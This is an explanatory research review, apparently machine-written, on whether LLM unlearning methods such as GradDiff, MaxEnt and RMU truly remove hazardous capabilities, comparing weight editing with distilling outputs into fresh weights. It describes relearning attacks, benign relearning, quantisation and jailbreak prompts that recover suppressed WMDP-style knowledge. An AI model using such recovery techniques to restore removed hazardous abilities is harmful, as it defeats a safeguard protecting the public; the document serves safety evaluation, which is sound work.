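# Does machine unlearning remove latent capabilities? Weight editing compared with training a fresh model on an unlearned model's outputs

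## What unlearning changes and what would count as removal

Machine unlearning refers to techniques for removing something from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term in 2015, and much of the early work concerned privacy. When a person withdraws their records, the operator has to undo the effect of those records on a model already trained on them. Researchers on large language models have since also used the term for methods meant to remove an ability, such as the ability to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

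Retraining without the offending material is the clean solution in both cases, but it costs too much for a large model. Most methods therefore adjust the finished model instead. The adjusted model usually stops showing the unwanted ability, but a little further training often brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, proposed training a second model, starting from random weights, to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs, and then using the second model in its place. They report that the second model learns the visible behaviour without the hidden ability. Judging that claim requires knowing what "hidden" and "removed" can mean for a model, which consists entirely of numbers.

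### From weights to probabilities

A language model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by its weights and mixes in information from earlier tokens. These intermediate lists are the model's activations. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add to 1. The result, written p(· | s; θ), is the probability of each possible next token after the text s, given the weights θ.

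Training compares these probabilities with real text. If the next token is y, the loss is −ln p(y | s; θ), which is close to zero when the model gives y a probability near 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The average over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss. Gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers this average.

Models with different weights can give identical outputs. For example, suppose a toy model with two weights, a and b, answers a·b·x to any input x. If a = 0, it always answers 0, whether b is 2.24 or 0.17, so no set of questions could tell these two versions apart. If both are then trained to answer 6x, a small gradient step changes a·b at a rate proportional to a² + b², which is about 5 for the first version and 0.03 for the second. The first starts learning more than 150 times as fast because of its larger b, which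 had no effect on its answers while a was 0.

A *latent capability* is one that a model does not show in its outputs but regains with far less training than a model that never had it would need. It corresponds to that large b. *Suppression* is a change that stops a capability from showing but leaves it recoverable from the weights. Lee and colleagues claim that language models behave like the toy, and that training can drastically change a model's outputs while its underlying capabilities stay intact.

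### Erasing records and removing capabilities

The privacy sense of unlearning has a precise definition. Let D be the training data and F the part to be forgotten. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper about how researchers use the word "unlearning", defines the goal as a model indistinguishable from one trained on D without F. Because training involves chance, the comparison is between two distributions of possible models. Exact unlearning requires the distributions to be equal, and approximate unlearning requires the distance between them to stay below some tolerance τ. Under this definition, the distance can be measured between weights or between behaviours. The models in the toy pair above behave identically but have different weights, so whether they count as indistinguishable depends on which distance is used.

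Capability unlearning defines the problem differently. In Lee and colleagues' version, the *reference model* is the original trained model, which has both the wanted and the unwanted capability. The *forget set* contains examples of what to remove, and the *retain set* contains examples of what to keep. Neither has to be a subset of the training data. The *oracle model* is trained from scratch on the reference model's data, minus everything directly related to the unwanted capability. In one experiment, the reference model trained on equal parts English and Korean text, the oracle trained on only the English, and the aim was to remove the Korean. In another, the aim was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

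Those boundaries are unusually clear. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) faced a much vaguer one in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The benchmark consists of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The unlearning method had no access to these questions. For biology, the forget set was a corpus of research papers, and the method had to generalise from those samples to the whole field. Yoon and colleagues point out that somebody has to draw a line in such cases, such as whether forgetting how to make a bomb includes forgetting the broadly relevant chemistry.

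Even a request to unlearn particular texts leaves open which examples to include in the forget set. Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied requests to stop reproducing a given song or book. Assembling the forget set by simple text matching often led to weak suppression. Choosing it with the evaluation in mind suppressed the requested passages almost completely, but also damaged the model's recall of other content.

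Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the deletion of specified data, and they class WMDP as a measure of capability suppression. This is mostly a dispute about a label, but their complaint that many papers count a failure to answer as forgetting, without considering how a model that never saw the material would behave, affects what counts as evidence. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested such a model, fine-tuned on profiles of invented authors with some authors left out. By GPT-4o's judgement, it gave confident but made-up answers to 74% of the questions about the missing authors. Its answers still overlapped considerably with the true ones (0.41 on ROUGE, a word-matching score that runs from 0 to 1), so a method that drives the overlap to zero has overshot the behaviour it was supposed to reproduce.

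### Three standard methods

The weight-adjusting methods most relevant here are GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU. Each minimises a loss with one term for the forget set and one for the retain set.

GradDiff, short for gradient difference, runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set and forwards on the retain set:

L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + L_retain(θ)

Both terms on the right are cross-entropy losses. Because of the minus sign, making the forget text less probable always lowers the overall loss, and this can continue indefinitely because −ln p has no upper limit. In Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment, GradDiff raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to about 35, which corresponds to a typical probability below one in a quadrillion for the correct token. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 5.08.

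Pushing the right token down does not make the model uncertain, as *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) points out. With four possible tokens, the probability that leaves the correct one can all land on a single wrong one, and the model is then as sure as before. MaxEnt, for maximum entropy, aims at uncertainty directly:

L(θ) = L_uniform(θ) + L_retain(θ)

Here L_uniform measures how far the model's probabilities on forget text are from the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K tokens in the vocabulary the probability 1/K. Yuan and colleagues compute this distance as ln K minus the entropy of the model's prediction. It lies between 0 and ln K, so it cannot grow without limit during training. They chose the uniform target because a randomly initialised model, which holds no information about the forget set, would predict that way. MaxEnt brought the loss on Korean to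 12.4, roughly the loss from uniform guessing among a quarter of a million tokens, and left the loss on English at 4.99.

RMU, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works on activations inside the model. Li and colleagues draw a random direction u once, as a vector of length 1, and keep it fixed. Write h(t) for the activations of the model under training at a chosen layer on token t, and h₀(t) for those of the frozen original. The loss is

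L = average over forget tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · average over retain tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

The constant c sets the target size of the misdirected activations, and α sets the weight given to preserving activations on harmless text. Training moves activations on hazardous text towards c·u, a large and meaningless vector that later layers process poorly, and leaves activations on harmless text where they were. In Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, RMU cut accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 58.1% to 57.1%.

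The method updates only three layers, and Li and colleagues remark that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", although those scores look like removal. Researchers disagree about how to classify such methods. *SoK* (2025), a survey, counts gradient ascent (the forget half of GradDiff) among the methods intended for removal because it changes the weights, whereas Yoon and colleagues classify it as suppression of output likelihood. The formulas support Yoon and colleagues' classification, because none of the three losses contains a term for how easily the capability would return. Gradient descent is therefore not steered towards destroying the capability rather than masking it.

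### Copying behaviour, and where the copy goes

*Behaviour matching*, also called distillation, trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The usual measure of disagreement is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(i) · ln [T(i) / S(i)]

The sum runs over all tokens i in the vocabulary, and T(i) and S(i) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token i. "Forward" means that the teacher's probabilities do the weighting, so that a student pays most for neglecting tokens the teacher considers likely. Suppose there are only two tokens, the teacher gives them (0.9, 0.1) and the student (0.6, 0.4). Then

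KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Swapping the roles of the two distributions gives 0.311, so the direction matters. The training signal on each token's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, here −0.3 and +0.3, so a gradient step raises the first score and lowers the second. When the two distributions agree, the signal is zero and training stops, whatever the student's weights are.

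A developer can distill the same teacher into three kinds of student, and the comparison between weight editing and retraining on outputs depends on which kind the developer chooses.

- **The old weights.** The student is the reference model itself, which still has the unwanted capability when matching begins.
- **Fresh weights.** The student starts from random values, and anything it acquires has to reach it through the teacher's outputs. Lee and colleagues call the procedure Unlearn-and-Distill when the teacher is a suppressed model. The result is a *fresh student*.
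- **A noised copy.** The student starts as the suppressed model after the developer has shrunk its weights and added random noise, by an amount that can be set anywhere between slight damage and a complete restart. This is UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs.

The toy model makes it plausible that the starting weights matter. Suppose the capability is answering 6x, stored in the weights a = 2 and b = 3, and the teacher always answers 0. Gradient descent in very small steps preserves b² − a², which is 5 for the original weights. Training therefore ends at a = 0 and b = √5 ≈ 2.24, which is the fast relearner described earlier. A student that starts near zero, say at a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, ends at a = 0 and b ≈ 0.17. Both match the teacher perfectly. A network with 100 million weights may not behave like this two-weight model, so this needs to be tested by experiment.

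### Why a relearning test needs an oracle

Since outputs cannot distinguish the cases, the standard test is a *relearning test*, which papers call a relearning attack. It trains an unlearned model further on the kind of data it was meant to forget and records how fast the capability returns. Lee and colleagues trained for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, from 0.001 down to 0.000001. They checked progress every five steps and used the result from whichever rate had recovered the most by that point. In the language experiment, this training used about 8 million tokens of Korean, under 1% of what the reference model had originally trained on.

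The speed of return means little by itself. Any model can learn Korean from enough Korean, and a capable model may pick up simple material quickly even if it is new. Imagine that an unlearned model climbs back to 60% accuracy in 100 steps. If an oracle given the same data, the same number of steps and the same choice of learning rates also gets there in 100, the test has found nothing latent. If the oracle needs 2,000, the unlearned model had a head start, and its old weights are the obvious place to look for it. Yoon and colleagues build the same condition into their recommendations: recovery through fine-tuning points to a lingering influence when a retrained reference model does not recover likewise. (A stricter variant, the held-out facts test, trains on some of the removed facts and scores the model on others.)

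For a fair comparison, the oracle also needs as much training as the reference model. In the arithmetic experiment, Lee and colleagues trained both models for 1,000 steps and filled the gap in the oracle's data with more English text. In the language experiment, the oracle trained on about 1 billion tokens and the reference model on about 2 billion, so some of the reference model's advantage could come from longer training rather than from Korean.

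If an unlearned model regains a capability much faster than the oracle learns it, that is good evidence the capability was latent, but a slow return shows only that the attacks somebody tried did not work. For large models, usually nobody has trained an oracle to compare against. Lee and colleagues had no filtered counterpart for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. We can use their WMDP results on it to rank unlearning methods against one another, but not to compare any of them with a model that never had the knowledge.

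## Tests that try to recover what was unlearned

Auditors of large models rarely have an oracle, so they need another way to tell recovery from fresh learning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed the held-out facts test, which scores the model on removed facts that the retraining left out. One stranger's birth year gives no clue to another's, so if the model starts giving correct birth years for people who weren't in the retraining data, those answers must already have been in its weights.

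### Scoring facts that the retraining leaves out

Deeb and Roger define removal by a thought experiment. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had dated from 1949 instead, and the training text had given that year. A method has removed the fact if the weights it produces would not have differed in any predictable way. With Y for the true answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning method, the condition is

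I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity does not help anyone guess the other. Nobody can compute this for billions of weights, but a successful attack shows that the quantity is above zero.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. One dataset pairs twentieth-century events with their years, another draws on MMLU, and a third is a version of WMDP without near-duplicates or questions that test a skill. Filtering left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. Deeb and Roger split each dataset into five parts of 157 questions, unlearned all five, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so a method had to suppress the fact itself, not just one way of writing it.

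They tested GradDiff, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, each at a strength that cost at most 5% of the accuracy on retained material. Their measure is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

Retraining the original model in the same way controls for practice with the question format. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. This rate slightly overstates recovery because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 70%, a model with no trace of the facts would still have a recovery rate of 36%, and a rate of 88% would mean that about 81% of the accuracy above chance had returned. Stronger unlearning made little difference. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the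 dates of events until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, held-out accuracy after retraining stayed high.

These results depend on the retraining facts revealing nothing about the scored ones. To check this, Deeb and Roger paired invented names with random birth years and retrained a model that had not previously been trained on any of them. Its best held-out score was 31.2%, not far above guessing. They could not run the same check on the historical dates because those were already in the model's pretraining data, and rough knowledge of the period may help it answer some of them.

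They also checked that the test finds knowledge they knew to be present. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze those layers and used GradDiff on the second half to hide only some people's birthdays. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. They acknowledge that the test could still miss hidden knowledge if each fact is hidden in a different place.

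The test does not cover capabilities. It relies on splitting knowledge into parts that do not help teach one another, which is hard to do with an ability such as programming. The 88% is therefore evidence about stored facts, not about skills such as Korean or multiplication.

### Why late-added facts flatter unlearning

The only result in unlearning's favour also came from the invented birthdays. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the birthdays, applied unlearning to remove them, and then ran the test. The recovery rate stayed below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers, but remained high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse.

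*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, found a similar difference. On average across eight unlearning methods, knowledge from pretraining faded more slowly than knowledge from fine-tuning. The paper also offers a mathematical reason. The model as it was before fine-tuning lacks the fine-tuned facts but keeps everything else, so unlearning can succeed by moving back towards it. No such model exists for pretrained knowledge, and the paper derives, under stated assumptions, a minimum amount of other knowledge that must be lost when pretrained knowledge is forgotten.

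This affects how to interpret a good benchmark score. TOFU, which consists of questions about invented authors, and MUSE, which uses news and books, both use fine-tuning to plant the target material before unlearning starts. WMDP tests knowledge the model picked up in pretraining, so a method that resists recovery on TOFU has passed an easier test. However, the birthday result comes from a single dataset, and an earlier version of the preprint found the opposite. In that version's dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining did recover the facts.

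### Relearning from harmless data

An attacker may not have any of the removed facts they want to recover. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied what they call benign relearning, in which the attacker fine-tunes on loosely related text that does not contain the answers. In one experiment, they unlearned 200 question-and-answer pairs about ten invented authors with gradient ascent, the forget half of GradDiff. They then retrained the model on pairs that never mentioned one chosen book by each author, and checked whether the model could again produce the book's title. In another, they removed Harry Potter material from Llama-2-7B, and the model produced Hermione Granger's name again after they retrained it on excerpts without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger".

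More than 70% of attempts to recover the unlearned material succeeded when the unlearning had been light. The success rate fell as the unlearning went further. On the invented authors, it also fell when retraining ran beyond 40 steps, so an auditor who trains for longer may be running a weaker attack.

For hazardous biology, Hu and colleagues retrained the unlearned model on general background from public articles, after checking that it contained no direct answers to their test questions. On one example question, GPT-4 rated the relevance of the original model's answer 8, the unlearned model's 1 and the relearned model's 8. It did not rate correctness. The unlearned model had produced garbled text, so part of the rise reflects a return to fluent writing.

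Such data can also work because it shares sentence form, not just subject matter, with what was unlearned. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that this cause has been overlooked, and that retraining on sentences with the same structure but different names can bring the forgotten answers back. That would make sense if unlearning mostly suppressed particular phrasings, and *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found this for methods that use a loss on the forget set. The study planted facts in models and unlearned them, then selected the models that matched a retrained one on the phrasings used in training. With no further training, these models' loss on new paraphrases of the facts averaged 2.82 nats below that of a model that had never learned them, or roughly 17 times the probability.

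### Rounding the weights

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, can restore supposedly unlearned knowledge. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so the developer rounds it to the nearest one. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and the nearest available values are 0.5 and 0.6. Both the original and the edited weight round to 0.5, so quantisation undoes the edit.

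Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) measured the effect again in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*. They tested NPO (negative preference optimisation), a relative of gradient ascent whose updates shrink once the model gives the forget text much less probability than the original did. On the books portion of MUSE, the score for remembered content after NPO was 2.10 at full precision, 2.12 at 8 bits and 30.30 at 4 bits. After RMU, that score fell from 24.44 to 8.16, but the score on content to be kept also fell by more than half, so the rounding had damaged the model generally. On WMDP, neither method showed any recovery. Accuracy after NPO was 28% at every precision, and accuracy after RMU went from 27% to 26%.

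The difference between the benchmarks may come from the size of the edits. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, note that removing shallowly planted text may need only a small change to the weights, while removing a broad concept may need a larger one. Recovering unlearned material by rounding the weights to 4 bits is therefore good evidence that it was only suppressed, but failing to recover it is weak evidence of removal, because rounding can only undo small changes.

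### From 78.9% to zero and back

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared several ways to recover what a single model had unlearned. They applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to carry out 100 requests to forget scientific abstracts and GitHub code. Accuracy on this material, the forget set, fell from 78.9% to 0. It stayed at 0 after the weights were rounded to 4 bits, and at or below 0.03% with paraphrased questions, a jailbreak prompt or five worked examples in the prompt. Brief retraining on the forget set restored it to 78.2%.

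They then varied the kind and amount of retraining data. The table gives accuracy on the forget set, with the amount of data as a share of the forget set's size.

| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Unrelated text cannot have taught the model those particular abstracts, so something useful must have survived the unlearning, though it may have been mostly general ability. In a neighbouring run with slightly smaller training steps, accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and the score on school mathematics problems fell from 39.6% to zero. A model that damaged cannot respond sensibly to any prompt, which would explain why prompting recovered so little. Predicting an abstract also depends heavily on knowing English.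 Xu and colleagues compare the original, unlearned and relearned versions but have no model trained without the forget set, so we can't tell how much of the 78.2% came from memory of the removed texts.

Their milder runs avoid some of this problem. In one RMU run, forget accuracy fell to 48.9% while retain accuracy stayed at 58.6%, so the model kept most of its general ability. Retraining on the forget set still undid the unlearning, raising forget accuracy to 79.8% and retain accuracy to 64.6%.

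### The standard methods in 2026

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models, though ones that are small by current standards. Gradient ascent reduced forget accuracy in Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, from 78.3% to 0.45%, and retraining brought it back to 79.7%. In Qwen3-14B, retraining raised it from 48.4% to 77.0%.

Fan and colleagues audited twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP. They retrained each unlearned model for 100 steps on text from the forget set and, separately, for 250 steps on unrelated tasks such as solving mathematics problems and classifying sentence sentiment. Both weakened the unlearning, and the forget text weakened it more. The ranking of methods depended on the attack. GradDiff and NPO generally held up better than RMU against forget text, but NPO did worse than RMU after training on the unrelated tasks. Methods with built-in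 protection usually held up better against both attacks.

Part of the advantage of GradDiff and NPO may come from damage to the model. Before any attack, the NPO model answered an open question by repeating a meaningless string. Fan and colleagues suggest that this loss of fluency may explain why such models resist jailbreaks. It could also make them slower to repair by retraining.

Two other 2026 works reach similar conclusions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tried three recovery methods on three language models after six kinds of unlearning, and found that the removed knowledge was often easy to recover. Questions that chain several facts together sometimes recovered more of it than direct questions did. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to mid-2026, found no family of methods that makes a model equivalent to one retrained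 without the forget set. The 2024 finding still holds for gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and RMU.

Researchers would like to detect suppression without running an attack each time. Ataee and Triantafillou measure how sensitive the loss on a given kind of text is to each weight, before and after unlearning. On WMDP with Llama-3.1-8B, RMU changed this sensitivity by about 7% for hazardous text, while three of the twelve methods changed it by less than 0.1%. A tiny change can reveal that an edit barely altered the model, but, as they point out, a large change does not prove removal. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) therefore checks internal measurements against actual relearning, with the attack rules and success criteria fixed in advance so that an auditor can't keep adjusting the attack until the result agrees with the measurement.

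### Stored knowledge or a general head start

A relearning test needs an oracle because fast relearning can also come from general features that help with any related task. In the toy model a·b·x described earlier, b may be large because the removed capability used it or because some other task uses it, and the relearning curve looks the same either way.

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tests image classifiers and subtracts the oracle's recovery from the unlearned model's. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, many unlearned models recovered more than their matched oracles. On Tiny-ImageNet, more of them recovered no better than the oracle, so even a strong recovery there would not show that anything specific had survived. *UNO* (2025) tested image generators using 20 examples and 50 training steps, and its results also differed by dataset. Every unlearned model regained less than the oracle on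 handwritten digits and more on celebrity faces, though this was a single run.

For language models, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes a retrained model in a relearning test on TOFU. Llama 2 rapidly recovered the unlearned answers after gradient ascent, NPO or training to answer "I don't know", while the retrained model resisted relearning better. TOFU adds its facts late in training, which should make them the easiest to unlearn, so this is evidence that these methods suppress answers rather than remove them even in the easiest case. However, the test measures each model's gain from its own starting point, which can mislead. Yuan and colleagues found that a retrained model writes fluent guesses that already share many words with the true answers. By contrast, a model that starts from gibberish can improve just by learning to write sentences again.

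*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this problem by comparing methods at nearly equal forget accuracy and by reporting the final held-out score as well as the gain. For arbitrary facts, the held-out score also rules out general features as the explanation, because general knowledge can't supply a random person's birth year, though it may well supply a plausible answer to a biology question.

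A model may also relearn an answer faster because it has had practice with the question. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) separates this effect from the effect of having learned the answer itself, though it studies forgetting during continued training, not deliberate unlearning. Models relearned old answers faster than they learned new ones, by an average of 0.177 nats over three runs. A follow-up added questions for which the model had learned a wrong answer of the right kind. If practice with the question were enough, the model should also have learned the true answers to these questions faster than new answers, but the average difference was −0.002 nats. The advantage therefore seems to come from having learned the specific answer, but it is modest, and only two of the three follow-up runs showed it clearly.

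Slow relearning is ambiguous too. Deeb and Roger point out that some methods aim to make fine-tuning harder, which slows relearning whether or not the knowledge is gone. Severe damage to the model also slows relearning. When Xu and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Qwen3-8B-Base with larger steps, retraining left forget accuracy at 0.03%, but retain accuracy was also 0.03%. To interpret slow relearning as removal, an auditor would need to show that the model still learns other new material at a normal pace.

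The held-out facts test does not apply to capabilities, so the best available control is a comparison with an oracle. The models that Lee and colleagues unlearned with GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU relearned quickly relative to the oracle.

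## Copying outputs into old weights and into fresh weights

Those models may fail the test because their methods aim at the wrong outputs. MaxEnt trains a model to spread its guesses evenly over the whole vocabulary, which a model that has never read Korean would not do. Such a model also would not avoid the right token as thoroughly as a GradDiff model does. The oracle's outputs would be a better target, and *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching* (Georgiev et al., 2025) makes matching them the explicit goal. Because the developer of a large model has no oracle, the method predicts the outputs an oracle would give and fine-tunes the existing model to match the predictions.

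Lee and colleagues asked whether reaching that goal would be enough. They used models small enough that they could train the oracle, train another model to match its real outputs, and measure how fast that second model relearned.

### English without Korean, addition without multiplication

The models are scaled-down versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 14 layers each. The models for the language task have about 100 million weights, and those for the arithmetic task have about 300 million.

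The English and Korean text comes from large public collections of web pages, and Lee and colleagues measured the loss on 500,000 unseen tokens per language. The reference model's loss on English was 4.94, which is equivalent to choosing among about 140 equally likely tokens at each step. This is poor performance, so an unlearning method that preserves the model's English in this experiment preserves only a weak ability.

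For the arithmetic task, Lee and colleagues generated a million problems, some as equations ("36 / 9 = 4") and some as short stories about marbles or cookies. They trained the reference model on one part arithmetic to three parts English text, and the oracle on one part addition and subtraction to seven parts English. Addition and subtraction, the skills to be kept, therefore made up roughly the same share of both models' training data. The reference model answered 87.5% of the addition and subtraction problems correctly and 86.8% of the multiplication and division problems.

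The multiplication task used only whole numbers from 1 to 20, which gives 400 ordered pairs. A model could therefore do well by memorising a times table, and the products in the test must also appear in the relearning data. The comparison with the oracle is still fair, because the oracle works with the same pairs. But it measures how fast a model learns a few hundred facts and some ways of phrasing them, which is narrower than a general ability to multiply.

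### Two students of one oracle

For each task, Lee and colleagues trained two students to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities, with forward KL divergence as the loss. One student started as the reference model, whose weights still held its full Korean or multiplication ability, and the other started from fresh weights. Both had the same architecture, teacher, training text, learning rate and number of steps. The training text included Korean and multiplication, so the students also had to copy the oracle's poor predictions on material it had never learned.

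In both tasks, both students' divergence from the oracle fell towards zero. Lee and colleagues then ran the relearning test on the two students and the oracle. The student with the old weights quickly regained the forgotten material, while the fresh student regained it slowly, at about the oracle's pace. The old-weights student was faster at every learning rate, not only at the attacker's best one.

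The two students differed only in their starting weights, so those weights must have caused the difference in results. Copying the outputs of a model that never learned Korean therefore did not make the reference model equivalent to one that never learned it. This weakens the case for better unlearning targets in general, since even a near-perfect copy of an oracle's outputs was not enough.

### Why equal outputs can come apart after one step

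Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, give a proof that helps to explain the result. They split a model into its last layer, W, and everything below it. The lower layers turn an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), which they call the model's representation, and the last layer turns that list into output scores. Suppose an attacker trains only the last layer, for one step of size η, on a single example x₁. The scores for any other input x then change by

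−η · [φ(x) · φ(x₁)] · g

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores on x₁. It depends only on the model's output and the correct answer, so two models with identical outputs have the same g. The bracketed term is a dot product, which is large when the model's representations of x and x₁ are similar and have large values. It depends on the lower layers, and the outputs don't determine it. Two models with identical outputs before the step will still have identical outputs after it, whichever example the attacker picks, only if these dot products are the same for every pair of inputs.

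The toy model a·b·x from the beginning is the simplest case. If a is the last layer, then φ(x) = b·x and the bracket equals b²·x·x₁, which is why the version with the larger b relearned much faster.

The proof requires exactly equal outputs and covers only updates to the last layer, whereas Lee and colleagues retrained whole networks. Dolgova and colleagues also ran experiments on image classifiers after eight kinds of unlearning. The more a model's features on the forgotten data differed from those of retrained models, the more it diverged from the retrained models during partial relearning. Correcting the features directly generally reduced this divergence, which is better evidence of a cause than the correlation alone.

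Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) also worked with image classifiers in *Erased, but Not Gone*, scoring the similarity of representations from 0 to 1. They removed one class of images from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, and trained ten models on the rest as a reference population. Another model trained the same way scored 0.800 for similarity to that population on images of the missing class. Judged by accuracy, an unlearning method called SCRUB looked perfect, with 0% on the removed class and 99.0% on the rest. But its similarity score was 0.517, lower than the 0.580 of the original model, which had never unlearned anything.

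A low score like this can have causes other than surviving knowledge. UNSIR, another method in the same comparison, scored 0.017, but its accuracy on the classes it should have kept had fallen to 27.6%, so its representations were badly damaged. A low score could also reflect a missing feature. Dolgova and colleagues construct a case in which deleting an arbitrarily small share of the data makes a retrained model learn a feature that the full model never had. Only a relearning test can show whether a difference inside the model helps an attacker, and in Lee and colleagues' experiment the difference did help.

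### How close the match was

The average divergence was close to zero but not exactly zero, and such an average can hide large relative differences in the probabilities of individual tokens. Suppose the oracle gives some Korean token a probability of 0.0001 and the student gives it 0.001, ten times as much, with the rest of the probability on other tokens in the same proportions. The divergence at that position is only about 0.0007 nats, but if the token is the right one, the student's loss is 6.9 nats, compared with 9.2 for the oracle. Forward KL is barely affected by such differences because it weights each token by the oracle's probability, and a model that knows Korean would give more probability to the very tokens that the oracle gives little.

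Some traces of the old knowledge could therefore have remained in the outputs. This would be easy to check, because a student with many such traces would have a lower loss on Korean than the oracle before relearning begins. If the two start with the same loss and diverge only during relearning, the traces can explain little of the difference.

Lee and colleagues also measured agreement only on the kinds of text they trained on. A Korean phrase in the middle of an English question, or a request to translate, might have drawn different answers from the oracle and the old-weights student. In that case, their outputs would match on web pages and arithmetic problems but not in general. Yong and colleagues prove that a model can match a retrained one's outputs on every example in a dataset and still have different representations. Their proof doesn't establish how much of the fast relearning in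 Lee and colleagues' experiment came from knowledge that better prompts would have exposed.

Neither gap is reassuring for an auditor. Nobody can reduce the divergence to exactly zero or test every prompt, so an auditor who measures outputs always faces the same limits as these experimenters, usually with a worse match and no oracle.

### Korean or a longer education

Another objection is that the old-weights student may have relearned faster because it had trained for longer. Its training to imitate the oracle used roughly as much text as its original training, while the fresh student had only the imitation training. In arithmetic, the old-weights student had trained for 2,000 steps in total, and the fresh student and the oracle for 1,000 each.

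To test whether the head start is general or comes from leftover Korean, someone could train another reference model on English and a third language, match it to the same English-only oracle, and then teach it Korean. If it learned Korean as fast as the original old-weights student, the head start would be general. I expect its speed to fall between those of the old-weights and fresh-weights students, since a second language probably helps with a third, but the experiment does not show how much.

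The lead author's later personal essay, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, takes a stronger view. He calls the oracle experiment the paper's core finding, ahead of the unlearning method named in its title. He argues that a network learns weights that are useful for prediction, and that the same weights support many behaviours, so capabilities are not stored separately. In his view, suppression breaks the link between a prompt and the mechanism that produces the answer, and a little training restores it. He suspects that no method will remove a capability from a finished model with little compute in a way that survives a determined attacker.

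That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. Lee and colleagues tested one objective, which rewards matching outputs and has no penalty for fast relearning. A method with such a penalty might fail too, but oracle matching gives no direct evidence about it. The author himself says he has no formal argument for why edited models must remain so easy to restore.

### Replacing the oracle with a suppressed teacher

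A developer who had already trained an oracle would deploy it instead of training a student from it, so the fresh student's slow relearning is useful only if the teacher can be another kind of model. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with teachers that any developer could make, by applying GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU to the reference model. Unlearning a model this way and then training a fresh student on its outputs is called Unlearn-and-Distill.

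Making the teachers was quick. GradDiff and MaxEnt ran for 100 steps on batches of four texts in the language task, and for 10 steps on batches of 40 problems in the arithmetic task. RMU ran for 500 steps in both tasks. Lee and colleagues tried eight learning rates for each method and kept the one with the best balance between retention and forgetting.

In the language task, the MaxEnt teacher's loss on Korean was 12.38, almost the same as the loss from uniform guessing (ln 256,000, or 12.45). Because MaxEnt trains directly for uniform outputs, this teacher's predictions on Korean were probably close to pure noise. The loss alone does not prove this, since a model could reach the same average by being confidently wrong about some tokens and right about others.

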